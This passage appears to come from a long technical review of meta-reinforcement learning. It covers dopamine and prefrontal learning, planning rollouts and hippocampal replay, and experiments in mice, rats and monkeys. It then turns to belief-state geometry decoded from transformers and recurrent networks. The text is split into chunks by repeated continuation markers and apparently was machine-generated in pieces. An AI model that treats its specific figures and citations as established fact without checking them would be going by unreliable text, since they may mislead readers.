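In this model, dopamine's only effect is to change weights in the basal ganglia network. An artificial burst right after the first choice makes the model more likely to repeat that choice. A burst at the time of the outcome strengthens the action just taken, poking the reward port, and doesn't affect the next choice between A and B. In the version of the 2018 theory where dopamine conveys reward information, the same burst would signal a reward and should change the next choice. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues found no such change in mice. This counts against that version on this task, but not against the original version, where reward is a separate input.

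### One network, trained by an implausible method

The rival model also separates two parts of the brain that the 2018 simulations mostly combine into one fully connected network. The data behind those simulations come from several regions. Volatility signals appeared in the anterior cingulate cortex, value signals and two-step behaviour involve the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and the orbitofrontal cortex may encode hidden states of a task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and aim to model the loop between cortex and striatum in more detail in later work. A single network can show that one learning process could produce all these signals, but it can't explain why each signal appears in a particular region.

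Training is a more serious difficulty. The simulations used an algorithm that changes the weights according to

change in weights ∝ δ × ∇ log π(a)

plus terms that train the value estimate and keep the choices varied. Here π(a) is the probability of the action taken, and ∇ is its gradient, which specifies how much each weight contributed to that probability. Dopamine could plausibly supply δ, a single number broadcast to many neurons. The gradient is different for every weight, and the computer calculates it by running the network's history backward, over 100 steps or more. Nobody knows how a brain could do this, or whether a cruder rule would train a recurrent network to learn so well. The theory's second premise therefore covers only part of what the simulations needed.

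The choice of LSTM units matters less, because the meta-reinforcement-learning theory requires only a recurrent network that can retain information for long enough. LSTM gates resemble a mechanism in an earlier theory, in which the striatum controls what enters the prefrontal cortex's working memory.

### Does the theory need Bayes-optimality?

The theory requires that the prefrontal cortex learn quickly through changes in its activity, using an algorithm that slower learning has fitted to the animal's usual tasks. That algorithm need not be Bayes-optimal. The prefrontal cortex would still be a meta-reinforcement-learning system if the animal stopped improving long before it reached the optimum, or had too few neurons to represent an ideal belief. Binz and Schulz's agents with limited description length, which matched people's choices in bandit tasks well, are suboptimal meta-reinforcement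 learners of this kind.

Ortega and colleagues' argument leads to a stronger prediction, that with enough training and capacity, an animal's choices should approach those of an ideal observer whose prior comes from the range of tasks the animal has met. *Meta-learned models of cognition* describes this source of the prior as the main difference from traditional Bayesian models of the mind, in which a researcher specifies the prior and the likelihood by hand. The prediction is hard to test in animals because nobody can list all the tasks an animal has met in its lifetime. A monkey's choices may look suboptimal in the laboratory but still be optimal for the world it grew up in.

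The theory proposes that dopamine builds the prefrontal algorithm, so disrupting brief dopamine signals while an animal is first learning the two-step task should prevent model-based behaviour from developing. It also proposes that the prefrontal network supplies V, so inactivating that network should remove the knowledge of task structure from dopamine signals. Evidence that within-task learning depends on rapid changes to synapses would be a much bigger problem for the theory than evidence of suboptimal choices. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026) reports recordings from rats in which prefrontal activity changes systematically as the animals acquire a new rule.

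### Adding time to think

The 2018 network responds immediately at every step, but people often stop to think. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) extended the theory by letting the agent choose between acting and planning.

Their task was a maze on a 4 × 4 grid, where leaving one edge brought the player back at the opposite edge. Each episode had new walls and a new hidden goal, and lasted 20 seconds. Once the player found the goal, it moved to a random place and had to return as often as possible in the time left. The agent had 100 recurrent units and could see the walls and its own position. Each move took 400 milliseconds. Instead of moving, the agent could perform a *rollout*, which took 120:

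1. The agent samples an imagined move from its own policy.
2. A small network, trained alongside the policy, predicts where that move would lead.
3. The agent continues from the imagined position, for up to eight moves or until it reaches the place where it believes the goal to be.
4. The imagined moves, and whether they reached the goal, become inputs to the recurrent network at the next step.

A rollout gives the agent more computation for choosing an action, but it can't improve the agent's belief about where the goal is, because it provides no new facts about the maze. In the standard theory, a single hidden state both represents the belief and determines how the agent acts on it. Rollouts separate these two functions and bring back actual planning, since the agent predicts the consequences of its moves before making them.

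Training took 8 million episodes, which covered about 3% of the possible mazes. With frozen weights, the five agents headed almost directly for the goal once they had found it. They used about 30% of their steps for rollouts and did more of them when they were far from the goal. Their reward fell when rollouts were prevented, and also when the same number of rollouts happened at random times, so the agents had learned when planning was worth the delay.

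Rollouts worked by changing the hidden state. A rollout that reached the goal made its first move more probable, and one that failed made it less probable. Jensen and colleagues compare this with an ordinary reinforcement-learning update, applied to the hidden state h instead of the weights:

Δh ∝ (R − b) ∇ₕ log P(τ)

where τ is the imagined sequence of moves, R is its reward and b is a baseline. If the sequence does better than the baseline, the update makes it more probable. The agents' moves kept improving with up to at least 15 rollouts in a row. When the researchers let the network run for the same number of steps but withheld the results of the rollouts, the improvement was much smaller.

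Ninety-four people also did the maze task. They tended to think for longer when the agent was more likely to plan, but the correlation was only 0.186. Distance to the goal predicted thinking time better, with a correlation of 0.272, and controlling for distance reduced the agent's correlation to 0.070. The model therefore improves only slightly on predicting thinking time from distance alone.

The hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, may provide the brain's equivalent of rollouts. When a rat pauses, its hippocampal neurons sometimes fire in the order they would if it were moving along a path, a pattern called *replay*. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed 37 recording sessions from rats that repeatedly returned to a home location in a maze with changing walls. Replays avoided the walls and passed through the goal more often than expected by chance. The rat's next move was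 more likely to match a replay's first move if the replay reached the goal. This link was absent on trials where the rat could not know where the reward was. When several replays occurred during one pause, the later ones were more likely to reach the goal, as were the agent's later rollouts.

These results fit the idea that replay improves the plan held in prefrontal activity, but a rat might replay the route home and then follow it because it already intended to go there. The recordings did not include the prefrontal cortex, so they could not show whether replay changed its activity. Unlike the people, the rats did not pause longer when they were further from the goal. The researchers think this may be because the rats had to wait between rewards anyway, so planning did not delay their next reward.

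People performed well in the maze task after reading the instructions and seeing a short demonstration, whereas the agents needed millions of episodes. Jensen and colleagues suggest that people may already have a general planning procedure that they apply to new tasks, while their agent had to learn both the maze and the use of rollouts from scratch. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* moves towards such a general procedure. For a small penalty, its meta-trained agent can take any of several "mental" actions, such as recalling a memory or simulating a future action, before it takes a physical one.

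## Tests of the hypothesis in animals

The prefrontal theory's claim that learning runs on two timescales could be true even if dopamine does not drive the slow learning, or if the fast learning is not Bayesian. Experiments in mice, rats and monkeys support the claim of two timescales fairly well. They provide much less evidence that dopamine drives the slow learning, and mixed evidence on whether the fast learning is Bayesian.

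### Two predictions from 2018

The theory of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) predicts that disrupting dopamine early in training will prevent model-based behaviour on the two-step task, and that inactivating the prefrontal cortex will remove the model-based part of dopamine signals. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have run either test on the two-step task, but two experiments each included part of what the tests require. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, silenced a prefrontal region in mice without recording dopamine. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues recorded dopamine and also disrupted it, but only in mice that already knew the task, and they did not silence the prefrontal cortex.

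Confirming both predictions would not show that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex, because they also follow from Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' rival model, in which the prefrontal network learns by prediction. In that model, the basal ganglia still need dopamine to learn which actions to choose, so an animal without normal dopamine signals would choose badly under either theory. Both theories also derive the expected reward from prefrontal activity, so silencing the prefrontal cortex should remove knowledge of the task from dopamine signals.

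The theories predict different prefrontal activity if researchers disrupt dopamine during training. If dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex, prefrontal activity should not track which second-stage state is currently better. If prediction trains it, the activity should still track the better state, provided the animal keeps visiting both states and observing the outcomes. A decisive experiment would have to record prefrontal activity during training as well as the animal's choices.

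### Blocking plasticity in mice

Hattori and colleagues tested the idea of two timescales most directly. Their thirsty mice chose between a left and a right spout on each trial. Before each choice, each empty spout received a drop of water with probability 0.6 on one side and 0.1 on the other, or 0.525 and 0.175. A drop stayed until the mouse collected it. The probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over many daily sessions, the mice came to rely more on which side had recently given water.

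The researchers call this improvement meta-learning because the mice got better at learning from each reward. But the mice faced the same kind of reversal every day, so the experiment did not test whether their skill carried over to new problems, which Harlow tested with new objects.

The theory attributes improvement across sessions to changes in synapses. To interfere with these changes, Hattori and colleagues blocked CaMKII, an enzyme that neurons need for a common form of synaptic strengthening. They gave neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes, a protein that blocks the enzyme under blue light. This prevents new strengthening but leaves existing connections intact. In separate groups of trained mice, they tested whether the region's plasticity and activity were still necessary.

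| Intervention in the orbitofrontal cortex | Timing | Mice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking plasticity | after every choice in 30 training sessions | 5, with 5 controls | slower improvement |
| Blocking plasticity | after training, in every other session | 5, compared with their own control sessions | no detectable change |
| Silencing the region | after training, on about 13% of trials | 6, with 5 controls | past rewards had little effect on the next choice |

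During the first five days of training, the mice with the blocker did about as well as their littermates. From day 6, they chose the better side less often than their littermates and relied less on past rewards (p < 0.0001 for both measures over days 6 to 20). The trainer did not know which mice had the blocker. The paper's abstract calls this plasticity "necessary" for meta-learning, but the results section describes only a delay.

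Blocking plasticity had no detectable effect on trained mice, which fits the idea that they learned from trial to trial through neural activity, but a small effect could easily go undetected in a group of five mice. The blocker also does not affect some forms of plasticity, including brief changes in how much transmitter a synapse releases. It acted only in the orbitofrontal cortex, so the mice could still have been learning through synaptic changes elsewhere, for example in the striatum.

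### What silencing the region did

The silencing experiment shows that trained mice needed activity in the orbitofrontal cortex to use what they had learned from recent rewards. When the researchers silenced the region in the interval between one outcome and the next choice, the mice fell back on a preference for one side rather than choosing at random. This preference drifted slowly over days and did not depend on which half of the brain the researchers silenced.

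On later trials, the influence of past rewards largely returned. This is hard to explain with the simplest version of the theory, since resetting an RL² agent's hidden state erases everything it has learned about the current task. The mice may have relearned some of what they had lost from new outcomes, the silencing may have been incomplete, or another part of the brain may have kept a record of recent rewards. Hattori and colleagues think that other regions help to maintain and update values.

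They also imaged orbitofrontal neurons in seven mice over many sessions and compared them with five recurrent networks trained on the same task. The networks' weights changed only between sessions of 500 trials, so within a session the networks could learn only through changes in their activity. With training, the value of the last chosen side and the combined value of the two sides became easier to decode in both mice and networks. The difference in value between the sides, which should determine the choice, became easier to decode only in the networks.

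The mice's neurons encoded value in ways that varied considerably between early sessions and then stabilised. The mice also came to use past rewards more consistently, and sessions with similar value coding tended to have similar behaviour. The researchers decoded changes from one trial to the next so that they would not mistake slow drifts in activity for value signals.

As a safety check, Hattori and colleagues measured value coding after blocking local plasticity for 30 sessions. It was unaffected, which they took as a sign that the neurons were healthy. This complicates the idea that local plasticity builds the value code, because the blocker should then have weakened the code. But they recorded from only one mouse with the blocker and one without, so the result is weak evidence either way about how the code develops.

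### A new foraging rule for rats

In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats as they learned a new rule. The rats foraged in a maze with three patches, each with two food ports. Each port had a reward probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. For the first week or two, these probabilities stayed the same for 60 trials at a time. The researchers then changed the rule so that the longer a rat went back and forth between the two ports of a patch, the less likely those ports were to give a reward. The reward probabilities recovered only when the rat went to another patch.

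Under this rule, it can make sense to leave a port that has just given a reward. The researchers fitted the rats' choices with a model whose "depletion factor" measured how far the rats allowed for the rule. A factor of 1 meant they ignored it, and the true value was 0.8. The fitted factor started near 1 and fell to about 0.8 within a week. By then, the rats often briefly visited a poorer patch and went back to the best one, even if the poorer patch had just rewarded them.

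The researchers recorded between 70 and 500 neurons a day. On average, individual neurons encoded value about as strongly on days 5 to 7 as on the first day of the new rule, but the way activity across the whole population developed over time changed. To measure this change, the researchers decoded a "switch value", which is high when another patch looks better than the current one.

When a rat leaves a depleted patch, its switch value is high. By the time it returns, the patch has recovered, so the value should be low. In three of the four rats, the drop in switch value between leaving and returning grew with training. The drop occurred before the rat found out whether the port would deliver a reward, so it probably reflects an inference that the patch had recovered.

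The effect of rewards also changed. On the first day of the rule, a reward in a newly entered patch lowered the switch value, as it should if the animal stays where it is rewarded. By days 5 to 7, the switch value rose even after a reward, which makes sense if the rat expects the patch to run down.

Some of this change could come from the analysis rather than the neurons. Sun and colleagues trained the decoder to reproduce values from the behavioural model, which by the end of the week assumed depletion. They guarded against this problem by leaving every trial on which a rat changed patches out of the training data. This protects well against a spurious drop on returning to a patch, but less well against a spurious effect of reward, which they measured by comparing a patch-change trial with an ordinary one. However, plots of population activity that did not use the model's values showed similar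 changes.

The recordings are consistent with a slow process that reshapes how the prefrontal cortex learns from reward. But the study was observational. It did not measure plasticity or manipulate dopamine, and nearly any theory would predict some change in brain activity when a rat learns a new rule. Hattori and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence for two timescales because it interfered with plasticity and activity separately.

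### Dopamine in trained mice

Neither experiment identifies the signal that guides the slow changes. Neurons can use CaMKII to strengthen synapses whatever that signal is, so Hattori and colleagues' results are compatible both with dopamine training the cortex and with the cortex learning by predicting its observations.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues manipulated dopamine directly. They trained mice for four to six weeks on a version of the two-step task in which the mice first chose left or right, and the second states were two reward ports, up and down. They then used light to activate dopamine neurons on a quarter of the trials, just after the first choice in some sessions and when a sound announced the outcome in others. The experiment used seven mice with light-sensitive dopamine neurons and five control mice without them.

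Activating the dopamine neurons just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice on the next trial (p = 0.008). Activating them at the outcome had no detectable effect on the next choice, even though real rewards strongly affected both dopamine and later choices. The data were about 21 times as likely if the activation had no effect as if it acted like a reward. When the researchers inhibited the neurons at the outcome in another seven mice, again with five controls, the corresponding ratio was about 16.

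A technical failure does not seem to explain the lack of an effect. In separate tests, mice poked a port repeatedly to receive the activation, and inhibition made mice less likely to repeat the action that came before it. In the two-step task, activation at the outcome led the mice to start the next trial sooner.

In these trained mice, a reward seems to affect the next choice through the information it provides rather than the dopamine it releases. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues think this may also explain why drugs that alter dopamine often have little effect on learning in similar tasks. The result is consistent with a prefrontal network that learns through its activity, whether dopamine or prediction originally trained it.

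The effect of activation just after the choice is harder to explain if dopamine only adjusts connections slowly, because a single burst should then make almost no difference to the next choice. Assuming that dopamine also carries reward information does not explain the effect, because activation at the outcome should then have worked too. The rival model can explain it through rapid changes in the basal ganglia. Trained animals may therefore have fast, dopamine-driven learning as well as learning through prefrontal activity.

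Because the mice were already experts, the experiment could not show how their prefrontal cortex had learned to track the better port. It is evidence about what dopamine does after training, so it does not test the theory's most distinctive claim, which is about dopamine's role during training.

### Signs of hidden-state inference

Dopamine recordings provide some of the best evidence that animals infer hidden states. In Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' mice, a reward at the up port reduced the dopamine response if the next trial led to the down port. Like the monkeys in the reversal task that Wang and colleagues simulated, the mice had apparently inferred the value of one option from an outcome on the other.

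*Belief state representation in the dopamine system* reports another sign of inference. Mice trained for a long time in two situations, one with small rewards and one with large rewards, then received rewards of intermediate size. Dopamine responses normally increase with reward size, but they did not increase steadily across these rewards. The paper's belief-state model explains this by proposing that the mouse infers which familiar situation it is in and compares each reward with what it expects there.

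A graded belief should also change gradually when the evidence is unreliable. Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025), in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex and recurrent neural networks*, studied a task in which one option was rewarded on 70% of choices and the other on 30%. These probabilities swapped once near the middle of each block of 80 trials. If an ideal observer gives a 10% probability that the swap has already happened, one unrewarded choice of the originally better option should raise this to about 21%, and three in a row to about 59% (ignoring the chance of a swap during those trials).

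The data came from two monkeys over eight sessions, with 573 to 1,023 neurons recorded at once in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Kim and colleagues found a direction in the population's activity that tracked the probability of a reversal. Activity along this direction generally increased after an unrewarded trial and decreased after a rewarded one, much as it would on a line attractor that adds up evidence.

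The activity was steady only at the start of a trial. When the options appeared, it began to move along a path that depended on its starting point. The paths for different reversal probabilities stayed apart, so the monkey's brain could keep the estimate while making a choice and receiving its outcome. A model that predicted each path from its starting point had an average error of 13% of the path's size. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings do not show whether the starting points form a true line attractor.

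They found similar activity in 40 recurrent networks, where they could also test whether it affected choices. Pushing a network's state towards a lower reversal probability made it switch its choice later, and pushing the state the other way on earlier trials made it switch sooner. In the monkeys, they showed only that natural fluctuations in reversal-related activity correlated with those in choice-related activity.

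### The reviewers' reservations

The networks provide little support for the idea that reward training produces beliefs, because Kim and colleagues trained them to imitate a Bayesian observer rather than to earn reward. The observer inferred when the reward probabilities had swapped, and the networks learned to change their choice four trials later. They may have developed a belief-like signal because of this training. However, Kim and colleagues point to earlier work in which networks behaved like an ideal observer without imitating one.

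eLife, which published the paper, rated the findings "valuable" but the evidence "incomplete". In the reviews published with Kim and colleagues' paper, one reviewer asked why they had not trained the networks to solve the task directly. This reviewer also found it odd that the Bayesian teacher used the outcomes of the whole block, including those that came after the swap it was estimating.

The same reviewer objected that the researchers aligned the trials to when the monkey changed its choice, not to when the reward probabilities swapped. Almost any signal related to reversals would rise before a change of choice and fall after it, so this pattern is weak evidence of a belief. Kim and colleagues replied that in earlier work, the neurons' activity had predicted when the monkey changed its choice, and that their main point was that the paths stay apart.

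Another reviewer argued that the researchers should have found the reversal direction from the networks' update equations rather than by regression, which can pick out activity that correlates with a computation without being part of it. A third reviewer could not tell how comparable the networks were to the monkeys' neurons.

Reviewers were harsher about *Change point estimation by the mouse medial frontal cortex during probabilistic reward learning*, which argues that the medial frontal cortex helps mice anticipate changes in reward. They accepted that the region is involved in the task but judged the evidence for anticipation "inadequate" because of problems with the task design and analyses.

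### Where the mice fall short of ideal

Even when mice seem to infer a hidden state, they do not use all the evidence. In Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' task, a failure is as informative as a reward. Leaving aside periods when the two ports were equally good, an ideal observer that starts undecided between them should put the probability that up is better at 80% after a reward there and 20% after a failure there. The mice responded strongly to rewards, but after a failure they were about equally likely to repeat their first choice whichever port it had led to.

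In Hattori and colleagues' task, a drop of water stayed in place until collected, so a neglected spout became steadily more likely to hold one. After eight choices in a row of the 0.6 spout, the 0.1 spout has a 61% chance of holding a drop, so it is briefly the better choice. The trained networks learned to take advantage of this by alternating between sides. The mice did not, and mainly learned to choose the side with the higher set probability.

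These shortcomings do not rule out meta-reinforcement learning, or even Bayesian updating from a prior that does not suit the laboratory. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues suggest that the mice may neglect failures because of the demands of foraging in the wild. To test this, researchers would need to raise groups of animals on different, controlled ranges of tasks and check whether the groups later learn from failures differently.

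## Reading beliefs inside a transformer

The methods described so far depend on a recurrent network carrying all its memory forward in one hidden state of fixed size. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, has no such state. Researchers have still found beliefs in transformers, some of them very accurate. But a transformer can access its whole input at every step, so finding a belief inside it doesn't show that the network uses that belief to compute the next one.

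### What counts as a transformer's state

A transformer turns each item of its input, called a token, into a vector. This vector is the *residual stream* at that position, and successive layers read it and add to it. Each layer has two parts. *Attention* brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small feedforward network, the MLP, processes each position on its own. At position d, attention adds

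c_d = Σ_{s ≤ d} A_{d,s} v_s

Here v_s is the *value*, a vector that the layer computes from the residual stream at position s. The weight A_{d,s} depends on how well a *query* vector from position d matches a *key* vector from position s. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

Keys and values from earlier positions stay the same when new tokens arrive, so the network can store them and reread them at every step. This store, covering every layer and every position, is what the next step needs from the past. A transformer is therefore still a state machine, but its state grows:

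sₜ = (sₜ₋₁, keys and values for token t)

The LSTM that Mikulik and colleagues used for prediction carries 64 numbers from step to step, however long the sequence. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small four-layer transformer in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Each layer has one key and one value per position, each made up of eight numbers, so the transformer has to store 64 numbers for every token, or 640 for its full context of ten.

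A transformer's complete state never merges two histories. After the coin tosses HT and TH, the stored keys and values at the first position differ, because one set was computed from H and the other from T. The residual stream at the last position may contain a compact belief, but it is only part of what the next step uses. Later positions also can't read anything the final layer adds to it, because each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream as it enters that layer.

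Mikulik and colleagues' feedforward agents, which received the last k steps as input, are an early and extreme case. Between steps, such an agent stores only this window of inputs. Each update adds the newest input and drops the oldest, and training doesn't change this rule. The agent does all its inference when it produces an output. With a window as long as the episode, it is the history machine from the earlier comparison, yet it nearly matched the LSTM on some tasks. A decoder might well find the right counts in its hidden layers, but those layers pass nothing on to the next step.

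A transformer lies somewhere between this agent and a recurrent network, since it stores the results of its computations along with its inputs.

### A fractal of beliefs

Shai and colleagues looked for beliefs in transformers that only predict the next token. Their training data came from *hidden Markov processes*, in which a hidden state changes at random and each change produces a visible token. For each token x, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x. If the row vector b is an observer's belief about the hidden state, Bayes' rule changes it to

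b′ = b T⁽ˣ⁾ / (b T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

The main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. An observer who starts with no information should form these beliefs:

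| Tokens so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Unlike in the coin task, the order of the tokens matters, because the hidden state may have changed since the earlier ones.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Updating on a token maps the whole triangle of possible beliefs to a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner. Further tokens shrink and distort these copies in the same way, which produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues calculated this pattern before looking for it in the network, so their prediction was much more specific than "the network represents the hidden state".

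They ran the trained transformer on every possible input sequence and recorded the residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers, after the last layer. They then fitted a linear decoder to predict the ideal beliefs from these vectors. The decoded points reproduced the fractal in fine detail, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

Several controls support this result. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the decoding error fell as the network's predictions improved. A decoder fitted to a random 20% of the sequences worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the decoded points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the decoder can't produce a fractal from arbitrary data. This test doesn't address the reservoir effect, because an untrained network's activity also depends on the true sequence. The relevant control for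 that effect is the comparison across training.

Mess3 is also limited as a test because the belief can be calculated from the ideal predictions. The ideal probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × (the belief in state A), and the same holds for B and C. Any accurate predictor must therefore contain information about the belief just before its output. The linear format is still a real finding, because the network outputs logarithms of probabilities, which are not linear in the belief.

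In a second process, RRXOR, different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. The process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats this indefinitely. For example, an observer who knows that the first random bit is next and one who knows that the second is next both predict 50–50, but they hold different beliefs. There are 36 possible beliefs in all. Shai and colleagues could not decode them accurately from any single layer, but could from all the layers together. Distances between the decoded beliefs closely matched those between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

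Combining the layers makes overfitting a bigger risk, because RRXOR can produce at most 512 different ten-token sequences, while four layers together supply 256 numbers for each position. The decoding error for RRXOR also fell as the network's predictions improved, which is some evidence against overfitting.

The RRXOR result is more surprising for a transformer than for a recurrent network, which has to keep such distinctions in its state. A transformer could drop them from the current position and recover them later by rereading the tokens. Perfect prediction also doesn't require the linear format. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR exactly without representing the beliefs linearly.

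They acknowledge that they found a representation of beliefs but did not test whether the network performs Bayesian updates. Their setting also differs from meta-learning because every training sequence came from the same process. The network could therefore store the rules of the process in its weights and had to infer only the current hidden state.

### Rebuilding the belief at every position

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out how a transformer arrives at such a belief. They trained single-layer transformers on several versions of Mess3 and found that the residual stream showed the expected fractal after the MLP, but a different fractal after attention.

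Bayes' rule is recursive, since each belief depends on the one before, but attention processes all the earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues propose that attention computes the best approximation available to it, which starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each token:

P(S_d) + Σ_{s ≤ d} [ P(S_d | z_s) − P(S_d) ]

Here S_d is the hidden state at position d and z_s is the token at position s. In one version, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.7 and emits the matching token with probability 0.6. If the current token is A, it raises the belief in state A by 0.267. A token n steps back contributes 0.267 × 0.55ⁿ. The network's learned weights decayed with distance at this rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present.

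After two As, the sum gives a belief of 0.747 in state A, close to the exact value of 0.735. The approximation gets worse when the evidence repeats. After a long run of As, the sum approaches 0.93, whereas the exact belief levels off at about 0.82. The MLP then has to transform the sum into the exact belief.

The theory also predicts when a transformer needs more than one attention head. If the hidden state changes often enough, the corrections should alternate between positive and negative with distance. A single head can't produce this pattern because its attention weights are never negative. In this case, transformers with one head learned only an incomplete version of the belief, and adding a second head fixed the problem.

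The architecture of these single-layer networks rules out recursive updating. The layer computes its keys and values from the input tokens and their positions, before attention or the MLP has acted, so the finished belief at one position can't affect the next. The network builds each belief from scratch. Deeper transformers could combine the two methods, because their later layers can read partly formed beliefs from earlier positions.

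### Comparisons with recurrent networks

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, searched for the same kind of geometry in transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks. They used Mess3 and two processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. Each of these two has a compact description in a more general mathematics, and one of the descriptions takes the form of a single quantum bit. (The networks and the data are entirely ordinary. Only the bookkeeping for the belief resembles quantum theory.)

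A linear decoder recovered the compact beliefs from both transformers and LSTMs. Across pairs of histories, the angles between the decoded beliefs matched the angles between the ideal ones almost perfectly (R² of 0.99 to 1.00). Networks with random weights gave poor fits for every architecture. On the quantum-like process, the decoding error fell by more than 80% within the first 20 to 40 rounds of training.

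The untrained control may be harder to beat on coins and bandits. A transformer with small random weights tends to attend to all positions about equally, so attention adds roughly the average of the values. After HTH, this average is two-thirds of the value for H plus one-third of the value for T, so a linear decoder can read the proportion of heads from it even though the transformer is untrained. Tracking a hidden state that changes requires more than this average.

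Similar geometry in the two architectures doesn't imply similar computation. An LSTM has only its hidden state to carry the past forward, so a belief decoded from the full state is at least stored where the network could update it. Riechers and colleagues expect differences in how architectures carry out the update to affect how they generalise.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) seems to contradict the first comparison. It concludes that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about a fixed fact but cannot track a hidden state that changes. In its task, every sequence came from a new hidden Markov process with five states and began with a description of that process. The transformer learned to track the hidden state and the LSTM did not, although the LSTM had more weights (4.77 million against 2.68 million).

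The difference between the tasks probably explains the disagreement. Riechers and colleagues' LSTM could build the rules of one process into its weights, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' LSTM had to remember a new set of rules and apply them at every step. Their LSTM also had nine layers, which may have made it difficult to train. Their broader claim that LSTMs fail whenever the hidden state changes is hard to reconcile with the Mess3 results, or with the recurrent agents that learned Kuo and colleagues' changing bandits.

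Another of their tasks shows the benefit of a growing memory more clearly. The networks saw 16 pairs of symbols, then had to give the partner of one of the symbols. The transformer was right every time, and Mamba, a newer design with a recurrent state, was right 97.8% of the time. The LSTM was right 0.5% of the time, about chance. A network with a fixed-size state has to hold all 16 pairs in that state, because any of them could be tested, whereas the transformer can leave them in its memory and look up the right one.

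### Stricter controls for decoders and plots

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used a network trained on nearly the same data as a control, which is more demanding than using an untrained network.

Jerpelea had a language model write 400,000 short documents while pushing its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The direction followed a hidden Markov process on a ring, staying the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moving to a neighbour. The text still looked fairly natural but contained a hidden variable whose exact posterior Jerpelea could calculate. A transformer with 110 million weights was then trained from scratch to predict this text.

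A linear decoder explained 49% of the variance in the ideal belief. Its best guess of the active direction was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew how the text had been made. For a control network, a decoder explained 41% of the variance on the same documents. The control network had trained on text with the same eight directions, but the direction jumped to any of the other seven instead of to a neighbour on the ring. Most of the first decoder's success therefore came from recognising the current direction, which doesn't require knowing the ring. Only the remaining 8 points can reflect knowledge of how the direction changes. The two networks scored the same on text before the first change, where that knowledge is useless.

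The same study shows that a plot of principal components can be poor evidence even for a structure that exists. When Jerpelea averaged the network's activity for each direction and plotted the eight averages on the first two principal components, they formed a ring in the right order. But the previous direction was always a neighbour of the current one, and traces of it remained in the activity for a few tokens, which pulled neighbouring averages together. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change, the ring vanished from the first two components. A targeted search then found a plane, accounting for 38% of the variance in the averages, in which they did form a ring. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted best.

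Principal components are more useful when a theory predicts how many there should be. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on tokens that combined the outputs of five independent processes, each with three hidden states. A belief about one process takes two dimensions, so five separate beliefs need 10, whereas a single belief about all combinations of hidden states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. After training, about 10 components accounted for 95% of the variance, compared with the 135 that the single combined belief would have needed. Networks 480 units wide, which had room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

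The networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later even when the researchers added dependencies between the processes that made separate beliefs slightly inaccurate. A decoder might therefore find separate beliefs that are only approximate in a network that has not finished training. The finding also suggests looking for a separate belief about each arm in a transformer that plays bandits with independent arms, although these experiments involved no bandits.

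### Fixed points, simulation and implanted states

A transformer has no fixed points in the strict sense, because every token adds to its store, even a repeated one. The residual stream at the last position may settle, as the ideal Mess3 belief does during a long run of As, but its next value depends on the whole store. To linearise the dynamics around a fixed point, researchers would first need a fixed-size summary whose next value depends only on its current value and the next token.

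A windowed agent has the opposite problem. After k identical inputs, its window contains nothing else, so it always reaches a fixed point, and any disturbance disappears after k steps. This is true with or without training, so the analysis would reveal nothing about what the agent has learned.

For a transformer, the state-machine comparison works in only one direction. If the transformer predicts coins perfectly, its full store can be mapped to the counts of heads and tails, but the store can't be recovered from the counts, as with the history machine. Failure to recover the store is a sign of surplus memory in an LSTM, which training might have removed, but in a transformer it results from the design and so is not evidence of what the network learned.

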